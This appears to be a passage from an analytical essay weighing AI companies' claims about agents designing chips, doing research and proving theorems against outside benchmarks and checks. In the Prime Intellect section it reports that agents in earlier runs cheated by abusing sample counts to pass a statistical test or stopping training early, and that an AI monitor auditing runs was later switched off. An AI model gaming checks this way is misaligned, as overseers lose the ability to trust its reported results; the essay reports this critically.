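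There are ways around these limits. The chip might fetch each weight once and use it for several conversations at the same time, or the model might need only some of its weights for each token, as K3 does. The simulation might also assume an external memory that delivers data faster than any real one could. The launch post doesn't say where the weights are stored, but the published design should make that clear.

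The simplest explanation is still that the model is tiny, which fits the word "nano". But "nano" may mean smaller than readers expect. Even the smallest model in *AIChipBench*, with four layers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, needs a table of over a million numbers just to represent its vocabulary, nearly twice what K3's chip could store. A chatbot's model would be thousands of times too large for this chip, so "8,700 tokens per second" does not describe a chatbot's speed.

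### Errors that appear several tokens later

Moonshot AI wrote that K3 "built, optimized, and verified" the chip in the same run, so K3 seems to have checked its own work. It is easy to do a poor job of checking circuits that run language models.

Such a circuit carries information forward from each token to the next. Wang and colleagues built a small one with a deliberate defect. The memory saves the same result twice if the next part of the circuit is busy for a few ticks. The stored information is wrong from the second token, the model's scores for possible next words from the fifth, and the chosen word only from the sixth, so a test of only the first five words would miss the defect.

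Agents make errors of this kind in practice. Wang and colleagues gave four coding agents 9,136 attempts at designing or speeding up such circuits. The agents could debug against one set of tests. An isolated grader then ran hidden tests and rejected 148 designs that had passed all of the first set. The accepted designs had passed hidden tests written by people looking for exactly this kind of mistake, but when Wang and colleagues regraded 69 of them on new text and under new conditions, without lengthening the required sequences, 45 failed.

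K3's chip may be better than that. But Moonshot doesn't say in its launch post how many tokens K3 checked or what it compared them with, so "verified" could mean anything from a few correct words to a thorough comparison with the original model.

Agents also succeeded 25 to 47 percentage points more often when the tests showed them the first stored number that was wrong than when the tests showed only wrong outputs. If Moonshot's engineers gave K3 a test setup that located errors this way, they deserve part of the credit, as Carlini did for the GCC harness.

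### What 219 words leave out

VerCore also stopped at a layout and a timing analysis. Its layout uses ASAP7, a "predictive" academic kit that models what a 7-nanometre process might be like. With it, Design Conductor reached 1.48 GHz, about 7% short of the target.

Krishna and colleagues compared VerCore's score on CoreMark, a standard processor test, with that of an old Intel laptop processor, the Celeron SU2300. But the Celeron's score comes from a physical chip. VerCore's layout also leaves out the caches, the fast memory next to a processor, so its score relies on a simulated model of them. The paper's title calls VerCore "Linux-capable", but the paper doesn't report booting Linux, and the only test programs it names are CoreMark and MD5, a short routine for computing checksums.

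Krishna and colleagues wrote that the 219 words were the only user input, but Design Conductor also had Spike, the RISC-V manuals and a knowledge base about chip design, and Verkor keeps the details of that system secret. The specification also already included several of the main design decisions, including the number of stages in the processor and how it stores its working values.

Somebody also had to learn how to write those 219 words. One line limits the average number of ticks per instruction to 1.5. Without it, Krishna and colleagues found, the agent would "sometimes" produce a much slower processor. They could know this only from other runs, so the reported 12 hours covers one run and not the whole effort. To their credit, they disclosed this. They also said that experienced human architects will remain critical for guiding such systems, an admission that carries some weight because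 Verkor sells the system.

The result met the same objection as CCC. Many RISC-V processors are public, and *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that people in the industry thought the models might have seen some in training. Verkor responded with a new design, VerTQ, which its agent built in 80 hours. VerTQ speeds up a method for compressing a language model's working memory, and there must be far fewer published designs for that than for RISC-V processors. This is a good reply, and a similar one applies to K3's chip, which runs a model with Moonshot's own architecture. But Verkor had tried the new agent on "many design tasks" and presented four, so the usual doubt remains about whether it published only its best results.

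### Designs that reached hardware

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which contains the strongest physical evidence so far. OpenAI's models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and in processors from the chipmaker AMD.

According to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, the Jalapeño work began in early 2025 with GPT-4o, now an old model. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimated that the models' changes reduced the cell area of two of the chip's main computing units by about 13% and 10%, and said tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

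Those tests can confirm that the redesigned circuits work, but not directly that the 13% is right, because that figure compares the real chip with a version that OpenAI presumably never made. This kind of estimate is still fairly reliable, since synthesis tools measure cell area well.

For AMD's main graphics processor, the models rewrote blocks that engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a measure combining power, performance and area. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture. OpenAI is again the source, but AMD could easily have contradicted a false statement about its own product. A company that spends millions to send a design for manufacture has strong reasons to check what goes into it, so AMD's decision is better evidence than praise from AMD would have been. The 14% figure is less informative because it describes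 the best block, not a typical one.

SemiAnalysis, an outside chip research firm, ran its own benchmark on Jalapeño with OpenAI's engineers in the lab. It concluded that AI had sped up the design, but it also credited OpenAI's spending, sensible design decisions and very strong team. A benchmark of the chip's speed can't show how good the chip would have been without the models.

People did much of the work in other projects that went beyond simulation. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote processors that ran on an FPGA, while a person set the goals, suggested design ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents ran 115 simulations and prepared 40 versions for the FPGA, but made only four runs on the board. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven chips from a student competition that passed every check before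 manufacture in SkyWater's process. The paper states, "The result is not that an LLM autonomously designed a correct chip." Students used a model to write and revise the RTL, and mentors and professional engineers finalised nine of the designs.

| Design | Furthest step reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| K3's chip | Timing analysis, with a library that no factory is known to use | Set the task; nothing during the run, according to Moonshot |
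| VerCore | Timing analysis, with a predictive 7 nm kit | Wrote the specification, supplied the knowledge base, ended the run |
| RISC-V processors in the FPGA study | Runs on an FPGA board | Set goals, suggested ideas, approved the work |
| Student competition chips | All checks before manufacture | Directed the model and finalised most of the designs |
| AMD graphics processor blocks | Tape-out | Designed and optimised the original blocks |
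| Jalapeño circuits | Measurement on the real chip | Designed the chip around them |

In these cases, the model did the smallest share of the work on the designs that got closest to a working chip. One reason is that changes to an existing block are easier to check than a chip designed from scratch, because engineers can compare the new circuit with the old one. Another is that few companies would spend millions to manufacture a chip that a model had designed and tested alone.

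### A score of 16.6%

On 14 October 2026, about a month before OpenAI's publication, Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released the benchmark Build-a-Chip-Bench. It requires agents to turn a specification into a routed layout, according to Wang and colleagues, and K3 and Design Conductor covered much the same steps in their demonstrations. The Information reported in *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* that the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%.

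The low score and the successful demonstrations can both be genuine. If 16.6% were a success rate, an agent would still succeed at about one task in six, and a company needs only one success to show in a launch post.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Moonshot chose a very small model, a slow clock and a free library. Benchmark makers have the opposite incentive, to make their tasks hard, because an easy benchmark soon becomes useless. ChipAgents' chief executive, William Wang, said this one is harder than existing benchmarks because it covers the whole design process.

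OpenAI's results also fit, because improving one multiplier inside a chip that experts are designing is a much smaller task than producing a whole layout. Zihao Wang warns against reading too much into vendors' figures for selected parts of the work. For example, Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reported getting to tested RTL up to 50 times as fast. If that stage took a fifth of a project, the whole project would finish only about 1.24 times as fast.

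ChipAgents has its own stake in the score because it sells agents that automate chip design, and a low score for general-purpose models suggests that chipmakers need a specialist. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* that the company had raised about $134 million in total by July. William Wang would not say whether Nvidia is an investor or a customer, according to *英伟达、ChipAgents推出AI芯片设计评测*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese summary of The Information's story. The 16.6% figure therefore warrants much the same caution as a figure from Moonshot.

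Research groups have since found low scores too, so ChipAgents' interest probably doesn't explain much of the result. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) reports 396 runs by six agents that also had to turn specifications into layouts. Independent software checked the results, and 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. Successful runs often improved their designs a great deal. In failed runs, agents lost track of how a change at one step affected another, discarded working versions, or couldn't repair faults the tools had already reported.

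In *AIChipBench*, the two best agents, which ran on GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies an agent's success rate at building a correct circuit by its success rate at speeding up a circuit without breaking it, so an agent that managed each half the time would get 25. Wang and colleagues didn't test K3, but Moonshot itself ranks K3 behind GPT 5.6 Sol and the earlier Fable 5, so K3 would probably also fail often if other people chose the chips.

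## Research tasks done by agents

AI companies demonstrate agents doing three kinds of research: reproducing a published result, improving a number that people already compete to improve, and finding something that nobody knew. The kind of result strongly affects how much outsiders can check without the company's help.

### The I–Love–Q relations

Kimi K3's launch included a reproduction of an astrophysics result about neutron stars, the small, extremely dense remnants of dead stars. A neutron star's moment of inertia, I, measures how hard its spin is to change. Its Love number measures how much a companion's gravity deforms it, and its quadrupole moment, Q, measures how much its own spin flattens it. All three depend strongly on the star's equation of state, the poorly known rule connecting pressure and density inside it. But Kent Yagi and Nicolás Yunes found in 2013 that any one of the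 three predicts the other two to within about 1%, nearly regardless of the equation of state.

Moonshot AI wrote that K3 reviewed and compared more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of Python, ran the calculation for more than 300 equations of state and built an interactive page for exploring the results, all in about two hours.

K3 had a great deal of help from the papers, which contain the equations, the numerical methods and the final curves. They also show that a relation exists, which was the surprising part of the original research. K3 could catch its mistakes by comparing its results with the published ones, much as Carlini's agents could with GCC. If one equation of state produced a point far from the published curve, the program probably had a bug. An agent doing new research has no published curve to check against, so it has to work out whether a surprising point is a bug or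 a discovery.

Handling 300 equations of state is less work than it sounds, because most of the difficulty is in the first. Once a program can handle one, it can loop through the rest, and two hours allows at most 24 seconds for each.

Moonshot AI named nobody who had checked the results and didn't say how closely K3's curves matched the published ones. This is less worrying than it was for K3's chip, because any astrophysicist with the code could make the comparison.

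The most interesting claim is that K3 "identified inconsistencies in published formulas", since that would go beyond reproduction. K3 may have found real errors, misprints that later papers had corrected, or two papers that define the same quantity differently. Moonshot's launch post doesn't list the formulas. If it did, a specialist could probably settle the question in an afternoon.

### One to two weeks of work

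Moonshot AI gave no source for its estimate that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks for the task, and didn't mention timing anyone on it. It gave no source for its estimate for the teaser video either.

One to two weeks is plausible, because reading 20 papers properly takes days, but the time depends on the researcher. Someone who already studies neutron stars may have a suitable program and need only a day or two, while an experienced researcher from another field might need a month.

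The estimate may also include work that a person would have skipped. A researcher who only wanted to confirm the relations would probably have tried about two dozen equations of state and drawn a graph. Agents produce extra work quickly, so counting the hours a person would need for all of it overstates the time saved.

The two hours also exclude the time people spend checking. At 40 hours a week, one to two weeks is 40 to 80 hours, so K3 appears to be 20 to 40 times as fast. Suppose an astrophysicist then needs two days, or 16 hours, to go through the code and the disputed formulas. That reduces the astrophysicist's own time by a factor of only 2.5 to 5. If nobody checks, the larger figure still applies, but the results may be wrong.

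Estimates of expert time are somewhat better evidence when they cover a whole set of tasks. The recorded estimates in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks, average 57.2 hours per task and reach 320 hours. They include tasks that agents do badly, while a company writing a launch post can choose the task with the most impressive time saving. Timing people on the same tasks, as METR does, is better still than estimating.

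### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains open models, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a study of how well agents improve a number. It describes 153 runs by 18 models on the same problem, the longest lasting more than eight days.

The agents had to train nanoGPT, the small language model that Moonshot used to test MiniTriton, to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, and each step adjusts the model's weights a little. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. They could change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and related settings.

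Each agent had eight powerful GPUs, a rulebook and instructions to keep beating its best result and never ask for input, but no internet access. To claim a record, it had to train with its recipe eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 rather than 3.28, so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand times.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best validated result for each model. These are some of them.

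| Model and harness | Steps after 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Length of run, in days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
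| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Codex | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7, Kimi Code | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7% |

No agent matched the human record, and one model, GLM 5.3, had no validated result. K3 did well, which gives some outside support to Moonshot's account of K3's coding ability. It also came well behind Fable 5, which is consistent with Moonshot's statement that K3 trails Fable 5 overall.

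Prime Intellect reported no cheating. It had designed the rules after earlier runs in which agents abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test or stopped training runs too soon. An AI monitor audited every run hourly, but after hundreds of clean reports Prime Intellect switched it off and checked for cheating when it reviewed progress or exported the logs. Cheating could have gone unnoticed after that, but the full logs are public.

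### How much luck there was

Two runs of the same model in the same harness typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point. If their true averages differ by 35 steps and the results follow a bell curve, a single run of each would put the wrong model ahead about three times in ten.

Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. Runs vary so much that the best of three beats the model's average by about 40 steps, so the table overstates how well most of the models usually do. This has little effect on comparisons if every model is treated the same way. But a company that compared its own model's best run of three with a rival's only run could gain an advantage larger than Fable 5's first-day lead over Opus 5 without publishing anything false. Prime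 Intellect disclosed its method and published a record of every run, so readers can allow for the selection.

The eight-run rule shows that a recipe works, but it doesn't remove the luck in finding it. Only more runs of the agent can show whether it would find an equally good recipe again. *EdgeBench* has the same problem on a larger scale. Single runs had long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks, while averages over all 134 tasks followed a smooth curve.

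K3 did 44 steps better in Prime Agent than in Moonshot's Kimi Code. This comparison needs particular caution because Prime Agent is Prime Intellect's own harness. The difference is also smaller than the usual gap between two runs on the first day, so it is weak evidence that Prime Agent is the better harness.

Repeated runs also make failures easier to interpret. Some agents handled errors and restarts badly, and a single bad run could have meant that the setup was broken. Prime Intellect mostly attributed these failures to the model because other runs in the same environment worked normally.

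The logs also show that agents checked their results more carefully in the good runs. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones often rejected an idea after a single test. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. The estimate of random variation in training in Prime Intellect's rulebook was slightly too large, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the variation itself instead of using that figure. Most of the top results came from these runs. A single successful run, even one with the same careful checking, could not have shown that the checking separated good runs from bad ones.

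None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. If the runs were comparable, the average rate of new methods could still be as high as about 2.4% per run. The lack of novelty surprised Prime Intellect, which couldn't tell whether it was due to the models or the task. The task probably explains some of it, since people had already searched the same small area for good ideas.

### The same model in May and August

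GPT-5.5 is near the bottom of the August table, but in May Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that it and Claude Opus 4.7 had both beaten the human record of 2,990 steps in two weeks of work on the same kind of problem. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps.

GPT-5.5 beat the human record in May and closed 8% of the gap in August. Both reports are accurate, and the model hadn't become worse, but the conditions had changed. In May, the two agents made about 10,000 training runs between them and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Agents in the earlier experiments could also read other people's entries, and Prime Intellect later thought they had relied too much on those entries. In August, GPT-5.5's best run lasted about a day, with no internet access. People had also improved the record by almost 400 steps between the two tests.

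People still contributed to many records credited to agents. METR (2026) noted in April that four entries in the contest's official history each credited an AI agent alongside a human. All four agents were specialised systems that teams had built for this sort of research, and METR considered the agents' contributions "relatively shallow".

### The vendors' smaller tests

AI companies run similar tests themselves and report them in system cards. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's test involves improving a model on a computer without GPUs. OpenAI's test, reported in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses another version of the nanoGPT contest and runs on one GPU for less than a day. Prime Intellect gave each agent eight newer GPUs and often several days.

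A company can repeat a small test cheaply and use it on a model before release, but a day may be too short to show whether an agent can keep improving. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was 25 steps ahead of K3 in Prime Agent. After about three and a half days each, K3 was 128 steps ahead. The first-day difference is well within the noise, so a one-day test could easily have ranked either model first.

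In a launch post, a company wants its model to look capable, but in a system card it may be trying to show that the model can't yet speed up AI research dangerously, so a low score is convenient. A short test on weak hardware would then favour the company by understating what the model can do. Cost is enough to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI kept their tests small, so the size of the tests doesn't show that either company wanted a low score.

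### Multiplying the factors of RSA-896

Anyone can check some results, even if they were hard to find. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896 (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public challenge, made by multiplying two large primes. RSA encryption is secure only because such primes are hard to recover. But a computer can multiply the claimed factors in a tiny fraction of a second, and if the product is RSA-896, the factors are right.

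Anthropic's interest in the result therefore hardly matters, because nobody can publish false factors and have them survive the multiplication.

The multiplication doesn't show what Claude contributed, though, because the factors would be the same if Weis had found them without AI. According to PostQuantum.com, the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs and used idle machines, so the achievement was mainly engineering. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu of Cognition had used the company's Devin agent to factor a slightly smaller challenge number. Two successes with different agents are better evidence that agents can do this kind of engineering than one would be.

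### Checking 17 million lines

A proof can be almost as easy to check if it is written in Lean. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude. It has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

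People checking a Lean proof mainly have to make sure that it proves the right statement, because a theorem named "Riemann hypothesis" could actually be something trivial. The communities therefore took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had already vetted it. They put it in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

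Computers can do the rest of the checking. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same proof. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then verified every step. Two of them have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks used an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

This is much better than checking a vendor's compiler with the vendor's own tests. Different people wrote the checkers, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo, which confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that Alpöge hadn't added an extra assumption. Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's own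 agent, but the result came from Lean's checker and an independently written one, and the scripts are public.

Anthropic had a strong interest in good news that week. A photograph in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) shows its executives celebrating the company's stock market launch on 19 November, the day before the proof came out. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said the obvious cynical explanation was false, but readers can accept the proof even if they doubt his denial.

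### What Alpöge contributed

Lean doesn't record who had which idea, so the best public evidence is Alpöge's account. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually, and had learned every tool he thought it might need. In October, an argument from OpenAI's models reminded him of a technique that proves a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, but with one crucial ingredient missing. He and Claude worked out new ideas in a toy version of the problem, and he then steered their work to the matching real setting.

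After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested how to supply the missing ingredient on the scale the proof needed, and much of the later work is in an area where he says he has "little mastery". Alpöge works for Anthropic and has a reason to praise Claude, but he also makes admissions that help neither him nor the company. He says he doesn't fully understand his own proof, and he gives credit to OpenAI.

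Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that the proof took months of extensive human guidance and that current AI could not have found it alone. He is right about the guidance, since Alpöge intervened a great deal by the standard that makes Carlini's GCC harness an intervention. But "months" may overstate the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

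Claude's success with Alpöge doesn't show whether it would have succeeded without him, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that AI couldn't have done it alone. Anthropic could test this by giving the same model the October argument without internet access and measuring how often it reaches a proof. Future models won't be suitable for this test, because they will probably have seen the published proof in training.

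Certification doesn't show why the proof works, either. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, but its second version, at 265 pages, still assumed thirteen hypotheses that are fully proved in the Lean version. The number of lines is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a version of the proof posted on 25 November has 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original.

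### Costs and other attempts

Alpöge announced the proof without saying how much computing it took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) rightly criticizes this omission, because the budget is part of what defines a capability. The title's claim is a reasonable guess, but without the figure nobody can tell whether a university department could have afforded the work.

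Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many other famous problems its staff tried, either, so the public may have heard only about the successes. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says one could ask of earlier proofs whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

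This is a good reply, because a company can't choose its target after the fact if everyone else has already chosen it. But it leaves out how many people tried the same problem. Thousands of people had presumably asked a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, including some good mathematicians with large budgets. One success among them shows that a person and a model can do it together, but it shows very little about how often they would.

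### Navier–Stokes and the credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary writing and in Lean.

OpenAI disclosed more about the effort than Alpöge did, and Shepherd (2026) summarises its account in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*. About 10,000 agents in the successful group worked at the same time for 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. The 88 hours amount to up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent, not counting the other groups. Partway through, a result about the related Euler equations was fed back into the search. If a person chose to do this,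 it was an intervention, and perhaps an important one.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, disputes the credit. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, cover the dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem together, using OpenAI's Codex in private sessions. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex in the preceding two months could have influenced its model. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the company denies any ties to other research.

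Buckmaster's complaint covers two possibilities. The model may have learned from his Codex sessions, which OpenAI's statement about the two months addresses. Or someone at OpenAI may have heard which approach looked promising and pointed the agents towards it. Even a rumour that the problem was close to being solved would help a company decide where to use 880,000 agent-hours. In either case, the agents would still have produced a correct proof, but there would be much weaker evidence that they could find such an approach unaided.

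Neither side is neutral, because OpenAI wants credit for its model and Buckmaster's collaborator works for OpenAI's main rival. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on 20 November. Their result confirms that they had a serious approach to the problem, but it can't show what OpenAI knew in September. OpenAI's run logs and internal messages could show when its agents first tried the method and what people had told the agents by then.

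## How vendors' figures compare with outside measurements

Nobody outside OpenAI can replay the 88 hours its agents spent on the Navier–Stokes problem. Benchmark scores are easier to check, because outsiders can often give the same model the same test. Several outsiders tested Kimi K3 within weeks of its launch, so readers can compare Moonshot's figures with theirs.

### Conditions behind K3's scores

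Moonshot's results table lists K3 beside five rival models, but its footnotes show that the six often weren't tested under the same conditions. K3 mostly ran the coding tests in Moonshot's Kimi Code, while the rivals ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or some other harness. Moonshot copied many of the rivals' scores from leaderboards, outside testers and the rival companies' own announcements.

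On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks, K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3 on the official leaderboard, which uses a harness called mini-SWE-agent. The small difference suggests that K3's result there doesn't depend on Moonshot having tuned Kimi Code to suit it. Either score puts K3 behind GPT-5.6 Sol (73) and Claude Fable 5 (70) and just ahead of GPT-5.5 (67). On Kimi Code Bench 2.0, an in-house benchmark, K3 did slightly better in Anthropic's harness (73.7) than in Moonshot's (72.9), and Moonshot put the lower figure in its table.

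Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests work on a command line. The *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* from Vals AI, an outside testing company, gives K3 a much lower score than Moonshot did. Vals AI ran all three of the models below in the same harness, Terminus 2.

| Model | Score in Moonshot's table | Source of that score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | Moonshot, in Kimi Code | 80.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0 | Artificial Analysis, in Terminus 2 | 80.5 |
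| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | OpenAI, in Codex | 85.8 |

K3's score dropped by 7.4 points, but Fable 5's dropped by 7.5, and Moonshot hadn't run Fable 5 itself. Both of Fable 5's scores come from outside testers using Terminus 2, so something else must have changed, perhaps the time limits, the effort setting or the treatment of refusals. K3 is level with Fable 5 in both columns, but its gap behind GPT-5.6 Sol grows from half a point to nearly five points.

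The harness can also affect a model's score. On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. On this benchmark, Moonshot favored its rivals by using the best score it could find for each.

Safeguards in the American models further complicate the comparison. On SWE-Marathon, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35, but Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks. It would have matched K3 if it had solved another fifth of those tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, usually weaker than Fable 5, scored 40 in the same harness, so the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's score.

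On Kimi Code Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks and scored 64.8, eight points behind K3. If each refusal counted as a zero, Sol averaged about 74 on the 70 tasks it attempted, slightly above K3's average over all 80. A customer whose legitimate job is refused can reasonably call that a failure, but an estimate of what Sol is able to do should exclude the refused tasks.

Moonshot also ran some tests on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. It adjusted SWE-Marathon's speed thresholds to suit the H20. But it took the score for GLM-5.2, a rival Chinese model, from its developer, Z.ai, which presumably used the original thresholds. On PostTrainBench, where agents train other models, K3 used the H20, while Opus 4.8's official score came from the faster H100. K3 scored higher, 36.6 to 34.1, even though the slower chip probably put it at a disadvantage.

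K3's lead on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, depends on one setting. K3 scored 91.2 when it could compress its earlier work to save space. Without compression it scored 90.4, the same score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot disclosed this in a footnote, but codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* repeated only that K3 had the top score.

### Third place

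Artificial Analysis (2026) published its own results for K3 the day after the launch. K3 ranked third on its Intelligence Index, which combined nine tests. codepointer gives the scores as 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.1 for K3 and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. Moonshot had claimed the same order, with K3 behind two rivals and ahead of the rest.

Vendors and outside testers agree much more on how models rank than on their scores. K3 came first on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows across several programs, in both Moonshot's run and Artificial Analysis's. But it scored 30.8 in Moonshot's run, which used a public subset of the tasks, and 53 in Artificial Analysis's own version. Comparing K3's score from one tester with a rival's score from the other would therefore be meaningless.

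Artificial Analysis also reported a weakness that doesn't appear on Moonshot's model card. On a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, K2.6, but its hallucination rate was higher, at 51% compared with 39%. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer.

The agreement about third place is good evidence that Moonshot reported its results honestly. It is weaker evidence that K3 is third at everything, because the two sets of tests measure similar skills. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index. Of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's launch post, 24 tested vision or agent work. None tested cybersecurity, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them.

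### Mathematics and cybersecurity

The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites Epoch AI data showing that K3 solved about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. Epoch AI has disclosed that OpenAI has access to most of the problems, but that can't explain Anthropic's scores.

The cybersecurity results came from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks and awards points for each stage a model reaches. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

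The second test was a 32-step task on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

Moonshot could have used that one completed run as a launch demonstration and truthfully announced that K3 had completed a test that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Without the other nine attempts, which K3 did not complete, readers would have learned little about its reliability. Even all ten attempts give a wide exact 95% interval for its success rate, from 0.3% to 45%.

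UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They ran few tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which customers can't do. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer would get from the American ones.

The size of the gap also depends on which American models K3 is compared with. Artificial Analysis had called K3 comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two weeks before the K3 assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave those two models 38% and 41% on ExploitBench. K3's 32% is below both scores but much closer to them than to 76%. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 differ by about three points between the two reports, so small differences across the reports mean little.

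An American official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude. The Decoder suggests this may explain why K3 is weak at cyber tasks, since Anthropic blocks the most dangerous cyber answers. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the mathematics score, because nobody blocks answers to mathematics problems. A general weakness on the hardest reasoning tasks would explain both.

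### A headline that outran the vendor

On 17 July, one day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the United States' commanding lead in advanced AI as "gone". Its main evidence was K3's position on the Arena leaderboards. K3 ranked first for front-end coding, where people vote on web pages, and above Opus 4.8 on the broader text leaderboard.

These results were real and independent of Moonshot, but journalists mistakenly treated votes on web pages as a measure of advanced AI in general. Moonshot had been more cautious, ranking K3 only third. An independent measurement is as easy to overgeneralise as a self-report, and perhaps easier, because readers are less suspicious of it.

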